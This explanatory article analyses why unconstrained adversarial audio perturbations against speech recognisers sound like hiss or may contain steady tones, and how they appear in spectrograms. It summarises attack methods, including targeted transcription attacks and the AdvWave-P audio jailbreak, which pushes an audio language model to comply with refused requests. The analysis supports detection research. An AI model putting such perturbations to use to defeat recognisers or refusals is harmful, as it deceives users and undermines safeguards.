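# Why unconstrained adversarial changes to audio can be heard and noticed

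## What is an unconstrained waveform perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a small signal that someone computes from a machine-learning model and adds to the model's input to make the model err. In audio, the typical target is a speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text. The perturbation makes the program write down a different sentence from the one a person hears. The original recording, which can be speech, music or street noise, is called the carrier.

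If the computation can alter every part of the recording, it often adds an audible hiss across the whole range of frequencies (spectral smearing). It may also add fixed-frequency tones, which are steady pitches that do not follow the speech. Researchers have documented the hiss many times, but there seems to be no published measurement of such tones as a general effect. A sound can be audible without being conspicuous, meaning likely to strike somebody as odd. For example, a listener may hear a faint hiss and blame the microphone.

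### Sound as a list of numbers

A microphone converts air pressure into a voltage, and a circuit measures that voltage at regular intervals to produce samples. Speech recognisers commonly work at 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz), so a four-second spoken command is a list of 64,000 numbers, called the waveform. Files often store each number as a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767, and software often rescales it to a decimal between −1 and 1, the scale used from here on. A waveform sampled at 16 kHz can represent frequencies up to 8 kHz, half the sampling rate.

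Nobody can read pitch off such a list. The discrete Fourier transform solves this by rewriting a stretch of samples as a sum of steady waves, each with its own frequency and strength. Applied to a whole sentence, though, it gives an average over all the speech sounds in it, as Aalto University's *Spectrogram and the STFT*, a chapter of an online textbook on speech processing, points out. The remedy is to cut the recording into short, usually overlapping windows and transform each one separately. This is the short-time Fourier transform:

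X(h, k) = Σ x[n + h] · w[n] · e^(−i2πkn/N), summed over n = 0 to N − 1

Here x is the recording, N the number of samples in a window, h the sample at which the window starts, and k the number of the frequency band. The factor w[n] fades the window in and out at its edges. The magnitude of X(h, k) measures how strong the recording is in that window and frequency band. A spectrogram is a picture of these magnitudes, usually in decibels, with time on the horizontal axis, frequency on the vertical axis and strength shown as brightness. Speech forms recognisable patterns in a spectrogram. The Aalto University chapter describes the pitch of the voice as a comb of horizontal lines, an abrupt consonant such as /t/ as a vertical line, and noisy consonants as bright areas at high frequencies.

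The choice of window length is a compromise between frequency resolution and time resolution. At a sampling rate of fs, a window of N samples lasts N/fs seconds and sorts frequencies into bins fs/N hertz wide. The product of the two is always 1, so narrower bins require a longer window. *Short-Time Fourier Transform* (2025), a lecture in an MIT signal-processing course, works through a musical example at 44,100 samples a second. Distinguishing middle C (262 Hz) from the C sharp above it (277 Hz) requires bins of 10 Hz or less, so each window needs at least 4,410 samples. Telling whether two notes sound together or one after the other requires windows shorter than an eighth of a second, or fewer than 5,512 samples, which leaves a narrow range of suitable lengths. For speech at 16 kHz, a 30-millisecond window holds 480 samples and its bins are about 33 Hz wide. A longer window would show a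 steady tone as a thinner line but blur a click.

### Adversarial examples, and how a program finds one

Write f for the model, x for the carrier and δ (delta) for the perturbation, a second list of numbers as long as the first. The altered recording is x + δ, sample by sample. It is an adversarial example if it closely resembles x and yet f(x + δ) differs from f(x). An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output. A targeted attack demands a particular output t, such as a sentence the attacker has picked, and then the problem reads:

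find the smallest δ such that f(x + δ) = t, with every sample of x + δ between −1 and 1

Four seconds of audio contain 64,000 samples the attacker can change, far too many for trial and error, so the attacker uses gradient descent. The attacker first defines a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the wanted one. Because a neural network is a chain of differentiable operations, the attacker's program can compute the slope of the loss with respect to each sample, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that sample alone increased slightly. Together, these slopes form the gradient. The program then shifts each sample slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

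Each step generally changes every sample, including those in the pauses between words, because the slope is exactly zero only in special cases.

Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced direct optimisation of the waveform to speech recognition. Most earlier work on adversarial examples concerned images. In audio, "hidden voice commands" had required new, noise-like sound, and the best targeted attack on existing recordings, Houdini, could only make a recogniser output phrases that sounded similar to the original. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's implementation of the DeepSpeech recogniser. They computed the gradient back through the network and the step that converts sound into frequency features, to the raw samples. They optimised the whole recording at once, whereas the builders of hidden commands had worked frame by frame. For each of 100 recordings from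 Mozilla's Common Voice collection, they chose ten wrong sentences at random, and the attack made DeepSpeech output every one exactly. It also made DeepSpeech transcribe clips of classical music as speech and output no text for clips of speech.

Carlini and Wagner found that a single-step method that works on images is much less effective on audio. The method moves every sample by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient at that sample. One such step could garble a transcript but could not produce a chosen sentence, because the loss stops falling a short way into the step. A targeted perturbation is therefore the sum of many small corrections to the whole waveform.

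Adding noise to the raw samples is still the usual form of attack, though some models now resist it. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a standard multi-step attack of this kind on Whisper-small, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. The attack raised the share of wrongly transcribed English words from about 5% to 61%. For versions of the model trained with adversarial examples, it raised the share to at most 10%.

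### How large is the change?

"Small" needs a definition, and the literature has several. The amplitude bound caps how far any one sample may move:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

After each step, the program clips any sample that has gone past ε back to ε. *SoundBreak* (2026), an attack on models that combine audio with two other kinds of input, limits 160,000 values this way, one for each sample in ten seconds of audio at 16 kHz.

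The energy penalty puts a price on the total instead. It adds the sum of the squared changes to the loss ℓ, with a weight c to balance them:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), where ‖δ‖₂² = Σ δᵢ²

Doubling one sample's shift quadruples its contribution to the penalty, so the penalty discourages isolated spikes. It also falls whenever any sample's shift is reduced. An amplitude bound alone doesn't favor smaller shifts within the limit, so a perturbation that reaches the limit at all 64,000 samples satisfies it as well as one that reaches it only once. Carlini and Wagner used both a penalty and an amplitude bound.

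Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how loud the carrier is. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) takes care of that by dividing the power of the original by the power of the perturbation:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(Σ xᵢ² / Σ δᵢ²) = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂), in decibels

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. Every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) converts a target SNR of s decibels into the cap ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−s/20), an energy limit that grows with the loudness of the recording.

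The root-mean-square (RMS) level, the usual measure of a signal's strength, is the square root of the average squared sample. If speech has an RMS level of 0.1 and a perturbation moves every sample by exactly 0.02, some up and some down, the perturbation's RMS level is 0.02. The ratio of levels is 5, the ratio of powers is 25, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 20 · log₁₀(5), or about 14 dB. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which tests attacks and a defence on two current speech recognisers, covers SNRs from 17 to 37 dB. On the same speech, those SNRs correspond to perturbation levels of about 0.014 and 0.0014, so the perturbation in this example has roughly twice the power of the strongest one in that range.

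Carlini and Wagner reported something that looks like an SNR and is not one. They compared peaks:

dB(x) = max 20 · log₁₀(xᵢ), and the distortion is dB(δ) − dB(x)

The result is negative whenever the perturbation's highest peak is lower than the carrier's, and a more negative number means a quieter perturbation. Suppose the speech in the example has a peak of 0.5, which is an assumption made for the arithmetic. The four measures then describe one and the same file like this:

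| Measure | What goes into it | Value for the same file |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude (L∞) | Largest change to any sample | 0.02 |
| Energy (L2, squared) | Sum of all squared changes | 25.6 |
| SNR | Power of the carrier over power of the perturbation | 14 dB |
| Peak measure of 2018 | Peak of the perturbation against peak of the carrier | −28 dB |

The gap between 14 and 28 exists because speech has high peaks but a modest average level, while this perturbation is equally strong throughout. A perturbation with high peaks of its own would narrow the gap. The average distortion of −31 dB in the 2018 paper is therefore not equivalent to an SNR of 31 dB. For an evenly spread perturbation, the true SNR could be much lower, and the paper does not report it.

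Carlini and Wagner give −15 to −45 dB as the 95% range around their average, so some perturbations were far louder than others. Each extra character in the target sentence added about 0.1 dB. Packing in text at the recogniser's maximum output rate, 50 characters a second, required a perturbation of −18 dB, and putting speech into music required −20 dB. Hiding speech altogether required the quietest perturbation, at under −45 dB. A refined loss lowered the average for ordinary sentences to −38 dB, but success was then certain only against the simplest way of turning the network's output into text.

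The paper calls the perturbation "nearly inaudible" and compares −31 dB to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. It says the measure may be imperfect and reports no listening test. The accompanying web page, also titled *Audio Adversarial Examples*, acknowledges an audible difference between a pair of recordings: "The difference is subtle, but listen closely to hear it."

An SNR for a whole recording is an average, so it can be high even where the perturbation is louder than the signal. Suppose the speech in the worked example contains a pause with a background level of only 0.001. The perturbation is still at 0.02, twenty times the background level, so the SNR within the pause is about −26 dB, while the SNR for the whole file remains 14 dB. *Hearing the Unspoken*, a 2026 taxonomy of acoustic attacks, partly avoids this problem by setting a minimum SNR relative to the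 segment of signal under attack, which helps more when the segments are shorter.

### Where may the change fall?

The measures so far describe how large a perturbation is, but not where in time or frequency it sits. For example, if the perturbation is a pure tone 64,000 samples long, randomly reordering its values turns it into hiss but doesn't change the largest value, the energy or the SNR.

Replacing the mathematical norm with an acoustic measure does not by itself capture what people hear. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) uses sound pressure level, which it describes as a more realistic measure of how people perceive noise. But this level is calculated from the perturbation's root-mean-square level, so it ranks perturbations of equal length in the same order as their energy does. People can hear a faint sound in one part of a recording and miss it in another, partly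 because of masking, in which a louder signal makes others at nearby frequencies imperceptible, as a demonstration page from UC San Diego explains.

A waveform perturbation is unconstrained if it may alter the audio at any moment and at any frequency that the samples can represent. Its size usually still has a strict limit. The 14 dB example is unconstrained in this sense even though no sample changes by more than 0.02.

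Published attacks show that limiting a perturbation's amplitude is separate from limiting where its energy goes. *Muting Whisper* (2024) puts a 0.64-second adversarial segment in front of the speech. The amplitude cap is 0.02, as in the worked example, but the perturbation has only 10,240 values and leaves the speech itself unchanged. The segment is limited in time but not in frequency. One of the comparison attacks in *TransferBreaker* concentrates the change where somebody is speaking, which also controls where the energy goes but not how much there is.

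Other methods do not add a freely chosen value to each sample. *Producing adversarial audio*, a write-up on attacking Whisper, adjusts the magnitudes in the spectrogram and converts the result back into sound. Its author says people can certainly hear the difference. The Interactive Audio Lab, a university research group, applies a filter that changes over time. Filtering rescales what is already in the recording, so silent parts stay silent. On the group's demonstration page, the additive attack used for comparison leaves noise at the end of a recording, where the filtered version has none.

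### Over the line and over the air

An attack also depends on how the altered sound reaches the model. In an over-the-line attack, the model receives the audio file directly, with exactly the numbers the attacker computed. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up, so the loudspeaker, room echoes and background noise all alter δ.

The 2018 attack worked only when the audio was fed directly to the model. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that their examples stopped working after playback through a loudspeaker, and even a little random noise added to the samples could make them fail. Making the perturbation survive synthetic noise raised its loudness by about 10 dB, and making it survive MP3 compression raised it by about 15 dB. Playback in a room is a harsher test than either. For its *Audio Examples*, Interactive Audio Lab optimised every attack through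 simulated rooms. It describes the perturbations as large and warns that the one from the plain additive attack "should be clearly audible".

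## Why does the optimisation spread energy across the spectrum, and where could steady tones come from?

Neither the loss nor the size limit accounts for how a waveform perturbation sounds, so its spectrum depends on the model's gradient and on how the size limit converts that gradient into changes to samples. A short algebraic argument explains why the result is usually hiss, and measurements support most of it. For steady tones there are only possible explanations, which nobody seems to have tested on an audio perturbation.

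### What an amplitude bound rewards

Write gᵢ for the slope of the loss at sample i. A small perturbation changes the loss by roughly

Σ gᵢδᵢ

so moving any sample against its slope helps, if only a little. Under an amplitude bound, the perturbation that lowers this sum the most is

δᵢ = −ε · sign(gᵢ)

Every sample moves the full distance ε, whether its slope is 0.001 or 1, so the pauses in a sentence fill with noise even when changes there hardly affect the transcript.

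The formula is exact for a single sign-based step. Over many steps, a sample reaches the cap and stays there if its slope keeps the same sign, but remains somewhere within the cap if the sign keeps flipping. Saying that nearly every sample ends up at the cap is therefore an approximation that depends on how stable the signs are.

Figures in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* allow a partial check of whether most of a clipped perturbation's samples reach the cap. One of its methods clips the perturbation to a cap of 0.12 in targeted attacks on five classifiers of everyday sounds. For four of the five, the average peak measure was −18.4 dB, which is 0.12 expressed in decibels, so the peaks reached the cap. Most samples can't have reached it, because the perturbation's overall level is too low. The recordings lie between 0 and 1, so their RMS level is at most 1, and the lowest of the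 five average SNRs, 22.7 dB, then implies a typical perturbation level of 0.073 or less. If every sample were at the cap, the level would be 0.12. The likely reason is that this method builds its perturbation from energy-minimising steps and clips only afterwards, whereas getting every sample to the cap takes something like sign-based steps.

### From plus and minus steps to hiss

Suppose every sample of δ is either +ε or −ε, and let ρ(m) be the correlation between the signs of samples m places apart. A standard result, the Wiener–Khinchin theorem, gives the average power at frequency f:

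S(f) = ε² · [1 + 2 Σ ρ(m) · cos(2πfm/fs)], summed over m = 1, 2, 3, …

If the signs are unrelated, every ρ(m) is zero and S(f) equals ε² at all frequencies. The change is then white noise, which people hear as hiss. A weak correlation only tilts the spectrum. For example, if neighbouring signs have a correlation of 0.2 and all other pairs have none, the power falls from 1.4ε² at the lowest frequencies to 0.6ε² at the highest, a difference of less than 4 dB.

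Taking the signs of the gradient also spreads energy from a narrow band to other frequencies. If the gradient were a pure 400 Hz sine wave, its signs would form a square wave. About 81% of that wave's power would be at 400 Hz, and the remaining 19% would be at 1,200 Hz, 2,000 Hz, 2,800 Hz and higher odd multiples of 400 Hz.

A flat perturbation spectrum matters because the spectrum of speech is far from flat. If the perturbation in the earlier 14 dB example has a flat spectrum, half its power lies above 4 kHz. If we assume for illustration that 1% of the speech's power lies there, the perturbation has twice the speech's power in that range.

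Clicks have a separate cause, which is short bursts in the perturbation. Changing one isolated sample by A adds magnitude A to every frequency bin, because a change that short contains all frequencies equally. More generally, a burst lasting d seconds spreads over at least about 1/d hertz, so a one-millisecond burst covers at least about 1 kHz. Bursts can arise where a few milliseconds of sound determine the model's output, or where a perturbation starts or stops without a fade.

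All of this is derivation. It assumes weakly correlated signs, and a speech model's gradient need not oblige.

### What an energy penalty changes

With an energy penalty, every bit of movement costs something. Near the optimum the cost of moving a sample slightly further equals the benefit, which gives

δᵢ = −(c/2) · gᵢ

The perturbation is now a scaled copy of the gradient, so a sample with a thousandth of the gradient gets a thousandth of the change. The same is true at each frequency, because the Fourier transform preserves energy. The penalty penalises a unit of energy equally at 200 Hz and at 7 kHz, so the perturbation has the most energy at the frequencies where the gradient is strongest. A broadband gradient still produces a hiss, but its loudness rises and falls with the gradient instead of staying constant.

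The amplitude bound wastes energy. By the same algebra, the sign solution needs N·‖g‖₂²/‖g‖₁² times as much energy as the scaled copy to lower the loss by the same amount, where N is the number of samples and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the slopes' sizes. If the slopes follow a bell curve, the factor is π/2, or about 2 dB. If a tenth of the samples carry the whole gradient equally and the rest have slopes just above or below zero, the factor is close to ten, and most of the extra energy goes to samples that barely influence the model.

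Real attacks follow these formulas only loosely, because networks are not linear and some optimisers divide each sample's step by the recent size of its slope, which makes the early steps nearly equal again whatever the penalty. In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, the alternative method penalises the perturbation's overall level instead of clipping it. In targeted attacks, its average peak measure ranged from −14.2 to −31.9 dB across the five models, so the peaks were no longer fixed at one value. For three of the five models, the SNR was lower than with the clipping method, so the perturbations were not consistently quieter. However, the penalty method also fooled the models more often, so the SNRs are not directly comparable.

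### How flat is a real perturbation?

In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how energy is distributed across the spectrum in AdvWave-P, an attack that adds a perturbation to a spoken request so that a model complies with something it would otherwise refuse. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, and limited the perturbation only by an amplitude bound of 0.01. Across 520 requests, they divided the perturbation's energy among eight bands of equal width on the mel scale, a scale of perceived pitch on which low-frequency bands cover fewer hertz. The two right-hand columns below come from dividing each band's width by 8 kHz, with the small gaps between bands split evenly.

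| Band (Hz) | Measured share of energy | Share in a flat spectrum | Measured ÷ flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–344 | 10.0% | 4.5% | 2.2 |
| 382–725 | 8.9% | 4.8% | 1.9 |
| 764–1,117 | 7.2% | 4.9% | 1.5 |
| 1,162–1,656 | 10.1% | 6.9% | 1.5 |
| 1,722–2,455 | 10.5% | 10.2% | 1.0 |
| 2,554–3,640 | 14.6% | 15.1% | 1.0 |
| 3,786–5,396 | 14.7% | 22.4% | 0.7 |
| 5,613–8,000 | 24.2% | 31.2% | 0.8 |

The spectrum is broad but not flat. Frequencies below 1 kHz hold 23% of the energy, compared with 12.5% in a flat spectrum. The densest band has about 3.4 times (5 dB) more energy per hertz than the thinnest. The highest band has the largest share mainly because it is the widest. The measured profile falls between equal energy per hertz and equal energy per mel band, which would be 12.5% in each row. This makes sense for a model that first sums energy over mel bands, though Chen and colleagues did not test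 this explanation.

The energy profile depends little on the random starting point. For 20 requests, the researchers computed the perturbation three times from different starts, and the rankings of the bands by energy had an average correlation of 0.97. The attack also relies on energy in every region of the spectrum. When they split the spectrum into eight bands of equal energy, deleting any one band from the perturbation cut the attack's success rate from 77% to between 7% and 16%.

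Measured by spectral flatness, which is close to 1 for white noise and close to 0 for a pure tone, attacked speech looks much like a noisy recording. Chen and colleagues tested flatness as a detector, scoring it by the chance that it ranks a random attacked recording above a random unattacked one, where 0.5 is guessing. On a subset of 50 requests, flatness separated attacked speech from clean speech perfectly, scoring 1.00, but it scored 0.57 against speech with ordinary added noise or compression.

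An older study reached a similar conclusion by filtering. DeSmet, Girard and colleagues (2023) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory attacked a classifier of one-word spoken commands in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*. They compared their method with two ordinary gradient attacks: the single-step sign method and a universal perturbation, which is one fixed signal meant to fool the model on most recordings. Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022), in an earlier version under the same title, plotted the spectra at an SNR of 10 dB and found that both ordinary attacks contained high-frequency components that were absent from the original speech.

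DeSmet and colleagues then passed everything through a low-pass filter, which removes sound above a cutoff, and used classifiers trained on filtered speech. The ordinary attacks changed 40% of the previously correct answers with the cutoff at 8 kHz, but fewer than 20% with it at 500 Hz or lower. A perturbation with its energy spread evenly up to 8 kHz would keep only a sixteenth of that energy below 500 Hz, a loss of 12 dB, so this decline is expected if the attacks' energy is broadband. The laboratory's own attack, which had to stay close to the spectrum of speech, changed at least 32% at every cutoff.

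At high volumes, random noise alone causes many transcription errors. Coda and colleagues played perturbations computed for the command classifier to the DeepSpeech recogniser at an SNR of 5 dB. The single-step attack made 62% of the previously correct transcripts wrong, compared with 48% for random noise of the same power.

These measurements cannot confirm or rule out steady tones, because the narrowest band in the table is more than 300 Hz wide and a tone inside it would only add to that band's total.

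### Tones from training for any time offset

An attacker who plays a perturbation on a loop cannot know when somebody will start speaking, so the perturbation has to work at every time offset. This changes which signals are effective.

The effect of an ordinary perturbation depends heavily on its alignment with the audio. A 4 kHz wave sampled at 16 kHz completes a cycle every four samples, so a delay of two samples, an eighth of a millisecond, inverts it. DeSmet and colleagues measured the effect of misalignment by looping a one-second perturbation at an SNR of 10 dB and varying its starting point. A perturbation trained without shifts changed 35% of correct answers at the offset it was built for and fewer than 15% at all the others. When they shifted the perturbation by a random amount at each training step, the rate stayed between about 30% and 37% at every offset. The pattern also held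 for recordings of electrical emissions from household devices, where the rate for the shift-trained attack stayed between 70% and 73%.

The study implemented each shift as a change of phase. Delaying a looped signal multiplies its Fourier coefficient at each frequency by a number of size 1, so the strengths of the frequencies stay the same and only their alignment changes. From there, a derivation leads to tones. Averaged over all offsets, the first-order benefit Σ gᵢδᵢ cancels for every frequency above zero, because each wave helps at one offset exactly as much as it hurts half a cycle later. What remains, to the next order, is

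Σ λₖ · |Δ(k)|²

where |Δ(k)|² is the perturbation's energy at frequency k, and λₖ measures how much a unit of energy there lowers the loss regardless of phase. For a fixed total energy, the best choice puts everything into the single frequency with the largest λₖ. The result is a steady tone.

The derivation holds only for small perturbations. With a louder one, adding energy at the best frequency may eventually stop helping, while adding it at the next-best frequency still does. Different words may also have different best frequencies, which would spread the energy further. An amplitude bound would add harmonics, because it favours a square wave, which has more energy than a pure tone with the same peak amplitude.

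The laboratory's experiment is a poor test of all this because the attack's spectrum was constrained. The training penalised any frequency at which the altered recording was more than twice as strong as the original, so it would have penalised a strong isolated tone. The paper does not mention tones. It shows that training for shifts makes a perturbation insensitive to alignment, but not what an unconstrained version would sound like.

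Looping a segment can create a pitch on its own. A segment that repeats every P seconds contains only frequencies that are multiples of 1/P hertz. For a one-second loop, these are 1 Hz apart, far too close together to hear as separate tones. A segment that repeats every 10 milliseconds has components 100 Hz apart and sounds like a low, buzzing note.

### Tones from a band the model always responds to

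If a model responds strongly to one frequency region in every window, its gradient will be large there throughout the recording. Under an energy penalty, the perturbation therefore concentrates energy in that region, which appears as a horizontal band in a spectrogram.

Whether the band sounds like a steady pitch depends on its width. Noise that is B hertz wide keeps a regular oscillation for only about 1/B seconds. At a width of 500 Hz that is two milliseconds, so it sounds like a coloured hiss. A tone that stays steady for a second needs a band about 1 Hz wide. A model that cuts the sound into 25-millisecond windows can barely separate frequencies less than 40 Hz apart within a window, so its sensitivity alone should produce a band of noise rather than a clean tone. For a steady tone, something else would have to keep the phase consistent from one window to the next.

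The Qwen2-Audio audit supports the milder half of this explanation, that the model shapes the spectrum. Chen and colleagues also ran the attack on LLaMA-Omni, another language model that accepts speech. On LLaMA-Omni, the band from 6.7 to 8 kHz held 22% of the perturbation's energy in about 17% of the frequency range, while the band just below it held 8% in about 18%. On Qwen2-Audio, the energy per hertz was nearly level across the top two bands. Both attacks used the same clean recordings, so the difference most likely comes from the models. Both profiles are still broad, and neither shows a tone.

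A third derivation suggests that the energy might favour quiet regions. Many recognisers take the logarithm of the energy in each band. The slope of log E is 1/E, so the same small change in energy changes the feature far more where the carrier is faint. The optimisation would therefore favour pauses and high frequencies where speech has almost no energy, at least down to whatever minimum level the software imposes.

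### Tones from strided convolutions

Some models apply convolutions to raw audio samples. A convolution slides a short filter, which is a list of learned weights, along the input and outputs one weighted sum at each position. The stride is the number of samples between positions, so a stride of 5 gives one output value for every five input samples.

During an attack, the gradient travels through these layers in reverse and has to turn one value into five. Each input sample collects a contribution from every output that used it:

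g_in[n] = Σ w[n − s·j] · g_out[j], summed over the outputs j

where s is the stride and w the filter. Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs*, point out that this is the same operation as a transposed convolution, the layer that many image and sound generators use to enlarge their data. If g_out is constant over time, g_in[n] depends only on where n falls within the stride, so it repeats every s samples. A pattern that repeats every s samples has its energy at fs/s hertz and the multiples of that frequency.

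The speech model described in *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) passes raw audio through seven such layers. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, the first layer's stride of 5 gives a period of five samples, which corresponds to a frequency of 3,200 Hz. The second layer's stride of 2 doubles the period to ten samples and lowers the frequency to 1,600 Hz.

| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Use of its inputs | Period in audio samples | Lowest frequency |
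|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | even | 5 | 3,200 Hz |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | uneven | 10 | 1,600 Hz |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | uneven | 20 | 800 Hz |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | uneven | 40 | 400 Hz |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | uneven | 80 | 200 Hz |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | even | 160 | 100 Hz |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | even | 320 | 50 Hz |

The fourth column shows why a steady tone might appear at 1,600 Hz. When the filter width is a multiple of the stride, the layer uses each input equally often. A layer with filter width 3 and stride 2 uses every other input twice and the rest once, so the gradient tends to be stronger at the inputs used twice, even if all the weights are equal. Layer 2 is the first in the model with this imbalance, but layers 3 to 5 have it too, so 1,600 Hz is one of several candidate frequencies.

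Several things could weaken the tone or remove it:

- The gradient arriving from deeper layers must have a part that stays constant over time. If it only fluctuates, the stride smears copies of those fluctuations around 1,600 Hz and produces no steady line.
- The first layer's filters determine how strongly 1,600 Hz gets through. A plain average over ten samples would cancel it completely, because ten samples are exactly one cycle.
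- The model has 512 filters in each layer, and their patterns may partly cancel.
- A sign-based step discards the sizes of the slopes. Doubling a slope at every other position leaves its sign alone, so the imbalance disappears. Only a pattern in which some weights reverse the sign survives, and then the step makes it stronger.

Models that start from a spectrogram also have a stride, the distance between successive windows. A stride of 10 milliseconds would put the corresponding lines at multiples of 100 Hz, but these should be faint because the windows fade in and out smoothly.

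### What measurements say about stride patterns

Researchers have observed the effect in the gradients of image models. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example: a 16 × 16 image of ones and a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, moved with a stride of 2. The gradient is −1 at every pixel multiplied by the negative weight and 1 everywhere else, which forms a regular grid. A sign-based step would preserve this kind of pattern. Kinoshita and Kiya fed a constant signal backwards through a layer of a small image classifier and saw a checkerboard, which vanished when they inserted a fixed smoothing filter before the layer. The smoothing also raised the classifier's accuracy on new images from 58.5% to as much as 67.1%, so the pattern had affected training.

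Reconstructing an image by gradient descent is the method most similar to an adversarial attack, as it also adjusts an input step by step. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes an extreme case in which a layer has a filter one pixel wide and a stride of 2. Only a quarter of the pixels receive any gradient through that layer, and the reconstruction is noisy.

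The audio measurements come from sound generators, which enlarge their data in the forward direction. In *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis*, Pons, Pascual and colleagues (2020) fed white noise into two untrained generators, MelGAN and Demucs, and found steady tones in the output, visible as horizontal lines in the spectrograms. Each enlarging layer adds a tone at its output sampling rate divided by the enlargement factor, so doubling the sampling rate from 4 kHz to 8 kHz creates a tone at 4 kHz. Later layers add their own tones and copy the earlier ones to higher frequencies. The tones appeared even though both generators use filters whose width is a multiple of the stride, which makes the filters cover the output evenly.

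They found that much of the tonal energy came from constant offsets inside the network, and that it dropped sharply when they removed the components that create such offsets. This matches the derivation for wav2vec 2.0, where the gradient needs a constant part to produce tones. They also found that training compensated for most of the tones, although some remained in informal listening, especially in silent passages and with unfamiliar sounds. There is no comparable reason for a recogniser's training to remove tones from its gradient, since nobody listens to the gradient. *Upsampling layers for music source separation* (2021) quotes a description of such tones as a "high-frequency buzzing noise".

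Recent papers report these spectral lines in AI-generated audio. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) describes peaks at frequencies that depend only on the network's layout, not on its training data or weights. *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) reports narrow peaks near 6 and 10 kHz in 200 recordings from the speech generator CosyVoice2. It traces them partly to the same mechanism, a constant offset that repeats with every output frame.

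The lines are easy to miss. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) compared smoothed spectra of generated music and real recordings below 5 kHz and found broad differences, but not the narrow peaks that theory predicts. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) found the ripples much clearer after applying a Fourier transform to the spectrum itself, which turns evenly spaced lines into a single peak.

All of these audio results come from the forward pass. Pons and colleagues note that when a convolutional network is used as a loss, its backward pass also contains a transposed convolution, which can put high-frequency patterns into the gradient. They call this "understudied for audio". They also observe that wide-band noise can make mild tones hardly noticeable, so the hiss of an adversarial perturbation might mask any tones caused by the network's strides.

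## What do the changes look like in a spectrogram?

A perturbation shows up in a spectrogram mainly where the carrier is quiet. The Fourier transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so in each window and frequency band the altered recording has the value

X(h, k) + Δ(h, k)

where X comes from the carrier and Δ from the perturbation. The spectrogram shows only the size of this sum. Where the carrier is 20 dB stronger than the perturbation, the size changes by less than 1 dB, too little for anyone to see. Where the perturbation is 20 dB stronger, the picture shows almost nothing else. Speech has plenty of quiet places: the pauses between words, the high frequencies during vowels, and the dark spaces between harmonics, which are the evenly spaced multiples of the voice's pitch.

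Adversarial changes may appear in a spectrogram as a raised noise floor across all frequencies, irregular patches at high frequencies, energy in pauses that used to be silent, or horizontal lines. Published spectrograms of attacked speech show the raised floor and the patches, and noise in pauses is also well documented. There seems to be no published spectrogram of horizontal lines produced by an unconstrained perturbation.

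### A raised floor across all frequencies

A perturbation with energy at every frequency raises the faint background level behind the speech, so the dark areas of the spectrogram turn into a grainy haze. Loud vowels still stand out, but the haze covers weaker details, such as upper harmonics and quiet consonants. It also reduces the contrast between the strong and weak areas that alternate several times a second in normal speech.

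Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *AdvReverb*, plotted spectrograms of a clean recording and of versions attacked under different limits on the perturbation. When the attack limits amplitude, noise fills the whole frequency range and hides the pitch and harmonics of the original. When it penalises energy instead, the noise is weaker, but many irregular artefacts remain at high frequencies. Listeners had little trouble telling either kind of attack from clean recordings. The figure covers only one recording, and *AdvReverb* proposes a rival attack that imitates reverberation, so the figure illustrates these traces but doesn't show how common they are.

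Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) made a second comparison in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, which studies perturbations that stop an eavesdropper's software from transcribing a call. They plotted five recordings, each altered by four methods. Three of the methods add a fixed perturbation that has to work on any recording. Their spectrograms show energy that is more evenly distributed and changes less over time, and the speech is less prominent. The waveforms also look rougher, with many small, rapid wiggles.

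These perturbations were loud. Unaltered speech averaged 3.99 on NISQA, a neural network that predicts how people would rate speech quality on a scale from 1 to 5, while the three additive methods scored between 1.33 and 1.71. The fourth method, the researchers' own, alters a compressed representation of the speech and generates new audio from it. It scored 2.45, and speech events remained clearly visible in its spectrograms even though the shape of the waveform changed considerably.

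The adversarial segment in *Muting Whisper* comes before the speech, so no other sound masks it. In the spectrogram, it is a block that fills the whole frequency range fairly evenly, so it would probably sound like static.

A perturbation with no size limit can be more powerful than the recording it is added to. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) includes an attack with no such limit on a program that removes noise from speech. The signal-to-noise ratio was about −2.9 dB, so the perturbation had roughly twice the power of the recording. If the perturbation's power were spread evenly across frequencies, only the strongest parts of the speech would be visible in the spectrogram.

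### Irregular patches at high frequencies

A perturbation made under an energy penalty is uneven because it follows the model's gradient. It is easiest to see at high frequencies, where speech is weak. There it appears as irregular blotches, whereas an amplitude-bounded perturbation looks like a smooth haze.

Consonants such as /s/ and /f/ are also bright at high frequencies, but a bright patch at 6 kHz in the middle of a vowel doesn't match the sound being spoken. To notice this, a viewer has to know what the speaker is saying at that moment or have the original recording for comparison.

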